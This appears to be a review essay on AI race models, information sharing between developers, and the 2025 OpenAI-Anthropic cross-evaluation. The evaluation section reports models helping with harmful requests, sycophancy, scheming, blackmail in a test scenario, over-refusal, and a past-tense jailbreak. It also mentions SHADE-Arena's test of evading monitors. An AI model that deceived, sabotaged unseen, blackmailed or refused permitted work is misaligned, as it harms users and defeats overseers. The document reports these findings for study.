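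Enmity and the number of teams often affect the risk more than information does. In the first case, moving from private to public information raises the risk by about 2 percentage points. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers it from 50% to 33% with private information and from 52% to 30% with public information. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first case is 70% with no information and 75% with either private or public information, so having no information makes a crowded, hostile race only slightly safer. More teams can also make a race safer, but only with private information and a high *µ*, because a strong team is then very likely to win.

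Armstrong and colleagues conclude that teams should share more when capability and enmity are both low, and keep what they know to themselves when either is high. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and so to reach agreements that would take the teams out of the race. This is a serious drawback, because developers that need to be two-thirds sure of each other before they will be careful, as in the previous section's game, won't reach that level of confidence by hiding everything.

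### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

In the Armstrong model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. This makes near ties very dangerous, because a trivial cut in safety can decide the race. Research seldom works like that, since a team that is slightly behind may still win through a better idea or luck.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the Armstrong model's set-up, with two players, but makes victory uncertain. It uses a logistic contest function, a standard formula that turns a lead into a probability of winning. A player whose score is *d* higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance turns into victory. A player ahead by 0.1, a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all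 precautions, wins 52% of the time at *m* = 1, about 65% at *m* = 6 and about 88% at *m* = 20. At *m* = 0 each player has an even chance, and as *m* grows without limit the result approaches the Armstrong model.

Higher decisiveness usually means more risk, whatever the players know. When decisiveness is low, giving up safety gains players little, so they mostly keep it. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found the same effect in a different kind of model, where every player ends up with a working technology and the least careful one determines the risk for all. Above a certain level of decisiveness, all players in his model drop every restriction, even if they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe. Finding this effect in two such different models is some reason to think that decisiveness matters. However, extra teams usually increase the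 danger in the Armstrong model, while in Polborn's the danger tends to be greatest with two rivals.

The main result of Emery-Xu and colleagues is that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In their leading example, with *µ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, the order switches at *m* = 6.

As in the match-ups above, players who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close compete harder. As decisiveness (*m*) falls, the harm from knowing that a race is close shrinks faster than the harm from not knowing. In a near tie, a player that cuts its safety by 0.1 raises its chance of winning by about 15 percentage points at *m* = 6 but by only about 5 at *m* = 2. Players who know they are close therefore have much less reason to cut safety as *m* falls, and both quickly become more careful. With private information, much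 of the danger comes from weak players who can't tell whether their rival is strong or weak. They are seldom in an exact tie, so a change in *m* alters their prospects less and they go on taking risks.

The information hazard (a risk that arises because true information becomes known) may also be modest where it exists. At the settings of the leading example, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of just under 50% for both private and public information. Those formulas describe the limit of very high decisiveness, so the gap between the two cases must nearly close again as *m* grows. At higher values of *µ*, the gap remains and public information is clearly riskier.

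Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count, since developers run risky tests during the race and a loser can cause a disaster too. In this version, the winner contributes a share γ of overall safety, between a half and the whole, and the loser contributes the rest. This makes every version of the race more dangerous, because each player gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care and relies more on the other's. With no information, an enmity of 0.9 and equal shares, each player's safety drops to 55% of what it would be if only the winner's counted. With private or public information, the likely loser also tends to be the weaker and less careful player, and its carelessness now lowers overall safety.

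They interpret decisiveness as depending on how well people understand the technology. Early on, nobody knows which approach will work, so a lead means little. Later, the remaining steps are clear and whoever is ahead will probably finish first. They therefore advise making progress visible early and being more careful about revealing it near the end. Like Bostrom's proposal to start open and close later, this requires someone to recognise when to switch.

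The players in this model are states racing for a military technology, and applying the result to companies is an inference. The equations don't depend on the technology being military, and an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented the same finding as one about AI. But a company that comes second can usually still sell its product, which suggests lower enmity and lower decisiveness than in a contest for military power. Companies also answer to courts and regulators, and employees who move between them take some knowledge of progress with them. These differences probably favour visibility. However, some executives may believe that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful system will hold a lasting advantage, and if they act on that belief, their race becomes more like the more dangerous military one.

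### What the Americans didn't know about the German bomb

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War to illustrate the danger of not knowing how far along a rival is. Some of the project's physicists, including Edward Teller, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Teller privately urged the government to allow more time for calculations and tests. The calculations made this outcome look unlikely, but he and others stayed worried until after the first test explosion. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to abandon the work if the chance of this catastrophe was above about three in a million, and that the estimate came out slightly below that. Polborn calls such precision a fantasy, because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model.

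The Americans pressed on partly because they didn't know how far Germany had got. Hitler had decided against a bomb programme. The memoirs of his armaments minister, Albert Speer, which Polborn cites, suggest that fear of an uncontrollable chain reaction played a part. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail. If the Americans had known the state of the German programme, they would have seen that their lead left time for all the checks Teller wanted.

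However, the example is weaker than it looks. In an endnote, Emery-Xu and colleagues report Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it had become apparent that Germany would lose the war. This good news about its rival didn't make the project noticeably more careful. A large organisation that has hurried for years may not slow down when its original reason for hurrying is gone.

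They also use this history as an example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was feasible, the Americans could forecast how long it would take, and funding grew rapidly. But the United States had also entered the war, which raised enmity sharply, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from decisiveness.

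Their Cold War cases suggest that knowing a rival's progress can either calm a race or intensify it, as the model predicts. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and would have hundreds of them as early as 1959. The Americans built as fast as they could, then learned in 1961 that the Soviets had four such missiles to their own 40. Knowing this earlier would have calmed the race. Knowledge had the opposite effect in the race to launch a satellite. President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American programme low priority. When Sputnik's launch in October 1957 showed that a close rival was ahead, he made the programme a top priority again, and an American satellite followed within four months.

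These illustrations were chosen to fit the model. In the missile and satellite races, "risk" also mostly means haste or the size of a build-up rather than the chance of an accident. The missile case does add bluffing, which the equations leave out. The Americans were wrong partly because Nikita Khrushchev had bluffed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A company with investors to impress may also exaggerate its progress. If rivals believe it, they will think the race is close when it isn't, and an outside assessor who can report the true gap could help.

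### People playing a race for money

The mathematical models assume that players work out an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave. They recruited 471 people through an online platform and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company in a technological race against one other participant. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice for that round. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount in experimental units worth two pence each.

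| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

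Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither of the main ones. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both versions. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. After seeing how people behaved in these two versions, they added the 10% version, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference only just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance.

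In exploratory analysis after the planned tests had failed, the clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals' choices. In one of the simpler statistical models, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The model registered in advance gives weaker support for this pattern (*p* = 0.057). Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

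Falling behind also seems to raise unsafe play, but less reliably than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest model, when both players had been safe in the previous round, being half a step behind instead of level was associated with about 16% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely significant, and it is no longer significant if the model leaves out the player's opening move. When the player had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the model instead estimates lower odds of an unsafe choice for a player who is behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that all these figures are associations and don't isolate the effect of one move on the next.

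The rules also give the whole prize to the player in front, even if the lead is only half a step. A player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds against someone who is always safe wins 100 units. Even in the riskiest version, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and an expected payoff of about 99, compared with 59 each for two players who are always safe. A setback harms only the winner, whereas a disaster in the Armstrong model harms everyone. The game therefore leaves out the main reason a developer might have for wanting its rival to be careful.

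The experiment's main limitation on disclosure is that every participant could always see the rival's progress, last move and accumulated risk, so it can't show whether hiding that information would have made them safer. Players who couldn't see the other side might have been calmer, or might have assumed the worst and chosen Unsafe from the start. The experiment does support part of the mechanism behind the models, since people seem to react to a rival's recklessness and perhaps to being behind. The natural follow-up would hide the rival's position from some pairs and the rival's choices from others, which could easily have opposite effects. Hiding choices would make it impossible to start safe and then copy the rival, which is the only stable strategy at the highest risk among four simple ones that Fernández Domingos and Han compare in a theoretical version of the game.

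### Knowing that a rival has slowed down

More recent economic models deal with companies directly, and they pay more attention to what a rival does than to how far along it is. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. The results in the abstract cover the number of firms, their resources, binding commitments and the entry of a cautious public project, but not whether firms can see each other's progress, so the paper doesn't settle the disagreement between Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues. When there are enough firms, they race even though reaching the goal has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit firms whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

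Their result on commitments comes closest to the question. If one firm can convincingly commit to working more safely and slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. To believe the commitment, rivals presumably need to see something of how the firm behaves.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this kind of information. It opens with remarks from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, where Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In the paper's model, two firms advance at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm's technology and disappears once both have stopped.

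If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a limited level of technology. A firm that stops knows its rival will notice and, with nobody left to outrun, will stop too. If the news is delayed, each firm would rather be the second to stop, so both wait. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop, overshooting on average by an amount comparable to the delay. If it is very long, racing forever can become self-sustaining, and disaster is then certain.

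Faster detection doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that suspect their rival might never stop, whatever happens. When trust is moderate, somewhat faster detection can make an early joint stop harder to sustain, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection makes the early stop possible again. When trust is very low, both firms race to ruin in every equilibrium.

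Since the two firms always advance at the same speed, neither has anything to learn about the other's ability. The case for developers showing that they have stopped, or are keeping to a safety standard, therefore doesn't depend on whether they should also show how good their models are, which is unsettled. In practice, it may be hard to show the first without revealing something about the second. Proof that a developer has halted a particular training run will usually reveal that the run existed and roughly how large it was.

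### What one would have to measure

Today's developers are somewhere between private and public information. Anyone can compare the models they have released, but not the ones they use internally. Each company knows its own latest system and has a good view only of what its rivals have released, which may be months behind their latest systems.

The leaders can already see from public scores that they are nearly tied, which is the dangerous kind of race. If their internal AI models are just as close, disclosing that would mostly confirm what everyone suspects. If one company is secretly well ahead, disclosure could calm both sides in theoretical models of the race, although the company behind might also learn something that helps it catch up.

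A rough estimate of *µ* is possible and would be useful. *µ* is the spread in capability between developers, measured in months, divided by the delay that full precautions cause. If precautions delay a model by two months and the developers' capabilities could lie anywhere within a twelve-month range, *µ* is about 6. With two developers and an enmity of 1, the Armstrong formulas then give a disaster risk of about 4% if progress is private and about 16% if it is public. If the precautions took twelve months, *µ* would be 1 and both risks would be 67%. Developers know how long their own safety work takes, and an outside assessor could collect the figures in confidence.

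Decisiveness matters more and is harder to measure. Possible indicators are how long a lead in released models lasts and how much extra revenue, talent or computing power it brings. If customers use several suppliers and followers catch up within months, decisiveness is low and visible progress is probably safer than hidden progress. The answer could be quite different if a company's best internal model greatly speeds up the development of the next one, because a small lead might then grow. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's study of its research bears directly on this possibility. Executives' beliefs also matter, because executives decide how much safety to give up based on the race they think they are in. Enmity is largely a matter of belief too, though profit-sharing agreements or stakes in each other's companies would be evidence that it is lower than the rhetoric suggests.

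Researchers could also observe how developers respond, without measuring the parameters. An embedded evaluator could record how much time a developer had planned for testing a model and whether it shortened the tests after a rival's surprise release, using expected releases as a comparison. If developers cut testing after surprises that narrow the gap between them but not after those that widen it, they are behaving as the race models predict.

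An assessor trusted by several developers could ask each of them, in confidence, how good it thinks its rivals' internal models are, and compare the answers with how good those models actually are. Accurate information would probably slow developers down if they tend to overestimate each other, as the Americans overestimated Soviet missiles. If they underestimate each other, as Eisenhower underestimated the Soviets before Sputnik, it would probably speed them up, and the assessor would do better not to share it.

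## Sharing safety methods and testing each other's models

People object less to sharing safety methods than to sharing news about capabilities. A safety method might be a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, or a test that reveals bad behaviour before release. A company that publishes a better way to catch a model sabotaging its work gives up little of its lead, because the method doesn't make a rival's model more capable. The company may even benefit when the rival adopts the method, since a serious accident at one developer could harm all the others.

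Bostrom judged openness about safety measures to be plausibly good both for people alive now and for the total well-being of future generations.

The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives an idea of how large the benefit could be. Suppose that two developers with an enmity of 1 could be anywhere within a twelve-month range of capability, and that full precautions take six months. The disaster risk is then 33% if each developer knows only its own progress and 42% if progress is public. If one developer shares a method that does the same job in three months, the risks fall to 8% and 23% respectively. These figures are only as reliable as the model, but risk plausibly falls because a developer gains less by skipping a precaution that takes less time.

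### When safer technology comes into use sooner

The safety gain shrinks if developers respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which is called risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), uses a mathematical model to work out when risk compensation could cancel the benefit of safety research.

In their model, two states race for a military technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3. In every period, each state has some chance of moving up a level and chooses whether to wait or deploy a version of the technology. A state at level 2 can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can't cause a disaster. The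 winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, where *e* is enmity, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity is below 1, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

If researchers make the most powerful version less dangerous, each deployment is less likely to end in disaster, but states that were holding back may decide to deploy. When one does, the other has more reason to take risks too.

In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time, both states wait, and if they draw level, they deploy only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the leader deploys the weaker version immediately, and if the states draw level, both deploy the powerful one. Below about 17%, each state always deploys the most powerful version it has.

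The paper's equations also give the chance that the race ends in disaster. The table uses the paper's settings, in which the leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more. The figures are illustrative and don't estimate the danger of any real technology.

| Danger of each deployment of the most powerful version | Overall risk, enmity 0.3 | Overall risk, enmity 0.6 |
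|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4% | 27% |
| 18% | 9% | 19% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

With an enmity of 0.3, research that reduces the danger of each deployment from 25% to 15% raises the overall risk from 4% to 16%. Further improvements lower the overall risk to 6%, which is still higher than the original 4%. With an enmity of 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful version at every level of danger in the table, so every improvement lowers the overall risk.

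Risk compensation is therefore most harmful when rivals are holding back and a discovery reduces the danger enough to tempt them to proceed, but not enough to make the technology safe. It is more likely to outweigh the benefit when enmity is low, because rivals then hold back more to begin with. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with more than two players, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. They suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety method until it reduces the danger substantially. Researchers could also concentrate on making a weaker version of the technology safer, so that states choose it over the powerful one.

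The paper is about states, although it mentions in a footnote that technology companies face similar pressures. AI companies release new models so often that they don't seem to be holding back most of their products. For models that a company would release anyway, a shared safety method should simply reduce risk. The objection is stronger when a company holds back a model because it can't control it. The company might decide that a new filter makes the model safe enough to release, even though the filter can't stop a determined attacker. If it also gives the filter to a rival that is holding back a similar model, both companies could release risky models.

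One solution is to ask for something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact in which the leading state shares technical discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. No outside authority has to enforce the pact, because each side does better by keeping it. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two states. A developer could similarly offer a safety method to a rival that agrees to hold back a dangerous model. It would have to share the method privately, since it can't attach a condition to a method it has already published.

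### Methods that also improve the product

Bostrom approved of openness about safety techniques only if it didn't reveal too much else. Training on human feedback shows how hard this condition can be to meet. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version together in 2017, as a way of teaching a machine goals that are hard to write down. Supporters of cooperation ask for this sort of joint safety research.

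In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no such training. The trained models were also more truthful and produced less toxic text. The method also made models much easier to sell. OpenAI then used it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew a great deal of money into AI development.

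People who fear a race can reasonably question whether publishing the method was wise, but publication may have sped up the race by only a few months. Companies have always wanted models that do what users ask, and would probably have found something similar before long. Nobody can measure the effect, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if the researchers had not published.

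A more recent example is reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in text before it answers. OpenAI (2025) credited reasoning with making its models both more capable and safer. A company that explained in detail how it trains a model to reason safely would probably also teach its rivals something about improving a model's reasoning in general.

Companies lose the least commercially by sharing methods that only make a model safer, but rivals also have the least commercial reason to adopt those methods. If a filter uses extra computing power or makes a model refuse harmless requests, a rival may read the paper and still leave the filter out. Methods that improve the product spread easily, but they may also speed up the race between developers. To get safety-only methods adopted, developers need to do more than publish them, for example by making them cheap to run or agreeing on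 a standard that requires them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

Tests should be easier to share than training methods, because a test can reveal how a model misbehaves without making it more capable. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, which took place in June and early July. Both companies published their results on 27 August.

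Anthropic and OpenAI tested only models already on the market. Each used the other's API, the interface outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the filters around its own models so the tests could run. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on it. OpenAI could see at least some of Claude's reasoning and quotes it in its report.

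| | Anthropic's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's models** | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| **Main subjects** | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, hidden sabotage | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming |
| **A strength** | o3 was often as good as or better than Anthropic's own models | Both models matched o3's perfect score at protecting a password |
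| **A weakness** | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests | The models refused up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy |

Anthropic did much of its testing with an AI agent that acted as a user. The main scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones, judged by Claude Opus 4. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with planning attacks and making illegal drugs, usually after a simple, direct request. Opus 4 did some of the same things but resisted more, while Sonnet 4 and o3 were more cautious. But o3 was sometimes too cautious and wrongly refused requests in about 4% of a set of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it agreed with users or praised them too much. In a few conversations, models from both companies encouraged users who appeared to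 be delusional.

In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models were the best at following a system message (the standing instructions for a conversation) when a user tried to talk them out of it. In the factual accuracy tests, which allowed no web search, they seldom gave false answers because they so often declined to answer. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers than the Claude models did, but it also made more things up.

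The Claude models did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. They also found that the Claude models did sometimes answer a harmful question if it was rephrased as a question about the past.

OpenAI also tested for scheming, such as lying about a task or deliberately doing badly on a test. It ran 13 artificial scenarios 100 times each and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. The results also matter to companies that read a model's reasoning to catch deception, because o3's written reasoning usually made it plain when the model was about to lie, whereas Opus 4's often gave no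 such sign before it deceived.

These results are not a ranking of the models. Anthropic used a text format that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using software tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI had designed most of its scheming scenarios to trip up its own smaller reasoning models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) calls o3 the most robust model, which fairly summarizes Anthropic's main results. But o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs of one fictional scenario, and a second AI agent that Anthropic used found it no better than the Claude 4 models.

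A rival has the skill to test a company's models and a commercial reason to look hard for faults, but it may also go easy on a company that is about to publish results on the rival's own models. The two companies exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to ask for gentler wording. Each report still describes serious faults in the other company's models, so any such bargaining probably had little effect.

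### What changed afterwards

Both companies reported improvements. Bowman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 was significantly better than Opus 4 at resisting misuse and moderately better at avoiding sycophancy. Anthropic also changed the standing instructions it gives its models. OpenAI said GPT-5 was less sycophantic, made fewer things up and resisted misuse better, partly because of a new training technique called Safe Completions.

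There is little evidence that the exercise led to these changes. GPT-5 came out in early August, only weeks after Anthropic finished testing, so most of the work on it must have been under way already. OpenAI says it was already prioritizing research on most of the problems Anthropic found. Neither company attributes a particular change in its models to the other's findings.

The companies did learn something about testing. OpenAI saw how its models behaved in situations it hadn't prioritized, such as whistleblowing, and concluded that shared testing software would make another round easier. Anthropic used the exercise to improve its own tools. Bowman and colleagues point out that no single team can explore all the ways to design a test scenario, which is a good argument for having several teams try.

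They nevertheless expect close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because it takes a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. They think publishing the tests would be an easier way to reach more developers. Anthropic has been doing this with SHADE-Arena, which measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing.

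### Attempts at a second round

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted such tests to continue. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that he thinks they matter more now that AI has entered a "consequential" stage. But according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, Anthropic revoked access to its models shortly after the tests, in a dispute over its terms of use. A company can look for faults in a rival's model by sending it thousands of requests, but it can also collect the answers and use them for distillation, which means training its own model to copy the rival's abilities.

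News reports in September 2026 gave conflicting accounts of a possible second round. The Information first reported the talks in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described them as ongoing. Under the reported terms, a legally binding agreement would give each company API access to the other's commercial models, and neither could keep the data it collected. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through. The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits Ehsan's version slightly better. Neither company seems to have published results from a second round.

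The proposed ban on keeping data was probably meant to prevent distillation. It would also make the tests harder to check, because a company that had deleted the conversations couldn't show them to anyone who doubted its findings. Like the 2025 exercise, the reported deal covered only commercial models. Such tests can find faults in models that people already use, but they come too late to stop a dangerous release.

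Ehsan goes too far in seeing the collapse as evidence of a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape, because the two companies had completed a voluntary exercise a year earlier. More likely, such exercises are easy to arrange once, when the stakes are low, and harder to turn into a routine with legal obligations.

OpenAI is also working on safety problems with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three hope to launch a body for safety standards by early 2027, without government oversight. If the body produced common tests, each company could run them on its own models and give outsiders comparable results without opening its models to a rival.

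The companies that most need help are outside these arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranks OpenAI first in risk assessment, partly because OpenAI works with a range of outside testers. None of the three failing companies took part in the 2025 exercise or appears in the reported plans for a second round. A private exchange among careful companies could make them more careful without improving the weakest developers. Publishing the methods would at least make them available to everyone.

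### What developers publish and what they keep

Developers publish some of their safety research. The two 2025 reports are examples, and researchers from several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also wrote a joint paper on monitoring a model's written reasoning. It is harder to find out how much they keep to themselves. Bowman and colleagues say that companies do a significant fraction of the work on testing models for harmful tendencies internally, and publish it after a long delay or not at all. They say this limits the exchange of ideas and allows blind spots to develop. Their account is useful because it comes from inside a developer, but it gives no figures and covers only one area of research. Outsiders can't work out the unpublished share by counting published papers, because they don't know how many results stayed in the company.

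Companies probably withhold safety research for various reasons. Writing up an internal test for outside readers takes time that researchers could spend on the next model. A description of how a monitor works can help an attacker avoid it, and a paper on a model's failures can embarrass its maker. Some safety results also reveal how a company builds its models, which was Anthropic's stated concern when it redacted METR's study of its research. Each of these can be a good reason in a particular case, but a company can give the same reasons for hiding a result it simply dislikes, and outsiders can't tell the difference.

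One popular proposal is to keep capabilities research private and publish alignment research, meaning work on getting models to do what their developers intend. This is a sensible default, and it would make more of developers' internal testing public. It works best for tests and monitors and worst for training methods, as the history of training on human feedback shows. Once tests are published, however, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the scores less meaningful. A company could reduce this problem by publishing the method and some examples while keeping other test questions private.

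The proposal also lets the company decide what counts as capabilities research. An outside assessor with access to unpublished work could review those decisions, perhaps by checking a sample of withheld safety papers each year and reporting how many had a good reason to be kept secret. The reports would reveal far less than publishing the papers would, and would give the first real measure of how much useful work is withheld.

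A company's lawyers and press officers might let it share a finding privately with rival developers even if they wouldn't let it publish the finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, could pass such findings on. But academics and smaller developers wouldn't benefit, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the exchange had much value.

### Whether anyone is safer

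No public study measures how much harm was avoided because one developer adopted another's safety method, which is the most important evidence needed. The 2025 exercise shows that rivals can find faults in each other's models. The improvements afterwards may have come from the exercise, but both companies were already working on the same problems.

Developers could make the effects of sharing easier to study by listing, with each model release, the safety methods they took from others and the date they adopted each one. An assessor could then run the same tests on a developer's models from before and after it adopted a method, and compare the change with that at developers that adopted the method later or not at all. Behaviour in tests is only a rough guide to harm in the world, but the comparison would at least show whether shared methods reach other companies' models and work there.

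The record should also include release decisions. A developer that has postponed a release on safety grounds might bring it forward because a rival's method now makes the model seem safe enough. This may be risk compensation. Whether the public is safer depends on how dangerous the model remains with the method in place and how many people use it. A company that counted only the attacks its new filter had blocked would miss the harm from a release that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

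## Publishing research, code and model weights

Publishing a model, or the methods for building one, does a great deal to help a developer's rivals compete, while publishing a safety test helps them little. AI companies shared models and methods freely for years, and some still do. Critics fear that this lets rivals catch up too easily and gives dangerous tools to people who would misuse them.

### How the leader runs out of time

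Bostrom argues that because anyone can use an algorithm without leaving less of it for others, giving algorithms away spreads them quickly and saves research groups from rediscovering each other's results. The effect on the pace of progress is less certain over several years, because a company that can't profit from its ideas may invest less in finding new ones. Bostrom guesses that a single developer that chooses to publish more speeds the field up a little, while a rule that made everyone publish could speed it up or slow it down.

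Faster progress leaves less time to prepare. Safety researchers may also gain less than others from more openness, since they already publish much of their work. But Bostrom expects openness to change the pace of progress only modestly, and he gives more weight to how far apart competitors are.

Sharing algorithms and code puts more developers close to the front, so the leader may not have time to add controls to its system before a rival catches up. Bostrom imagines a leader that needs six months to add controls to a finished system, perhaps because they depend on the system's details and could not have been added earlier. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first. If its nearest rival is only two months behind, the rival catches up with four months of the work left, and it may not stop to add controls of its own.

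A leader with time to spare could also run a slower but safer system while its researchers looked for a better one. In a close race, it would have to give up either the safer design or the lead.

In Stafford and colleagues' race model, when rivals are moderately hostile, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up, which supports Bostrom. But when rivals are highly hostile, the risk they share can fall if the laggard catches up, presumably because a losing state has more reason to gamble.

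Bostrom weighs the loss of time against the benefits of involving more people. Outsiders can notice dangers that a project's own staff have explained away. He compares this to the dispute over experiments that make flu viruses spread more easily, in which epidemiologists questioned the judgement of flu researchers in a neighbouring field. Openness also makes it harder for a small group to keep the gains from advanced AI for itself, which Elon Musk gave as a reason for founding OpenAI.

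A footnote in Bostrom's paper shows how much publication could help small groups. If advanced AI needs *k* key ideas and each researcher has a given idea at a rate of *r* a year, a group of *n* people working for *y* years finds all the ideas with probability (1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*. If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10% chance of finding any particular idea and a group of ten has about a 63% chance. The group is about 13,000 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all five ideas when five are needed and none are published, but only about seven times as likely to complete the set if four are already published.

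Openness may not spread power as intended. When most ideas are public and computing power is plentiful, a small group that supplies the last missing idea could gain the power that openness was supposed to spread. When computing power is scarce, influence goes to those who can buy enough of it, mainly large companies and governments. The second case seems closer to the present, because training a frontier model is expensive.

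Bostrom calls his conclusions tentative and puts no numbers on these effects. Some of the benefits don't require publication. Outsiders can examine a system under a confidentiality agreement, and society can prepare for new capabilities without seeing the code. Of the benefits, spreading power most clearly depends on giving the technology away, and it also brings competitors closest together.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

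Publication can do harm even if nobody is racing. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether a piece of published research is more useful to people who want to misuse a technology or to people who want to stop them.

Attackers gain from published research only if they can use it and wouldn't have obtained the same knowledge anyway, so those who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Which attackers these are depends on what the developer releases. A new idea helps expert groups that had missed it, code helps people with less skill, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. Defenders gain if they learn something new from the research, a good defence exists and they can get that defence to everyone at risk.

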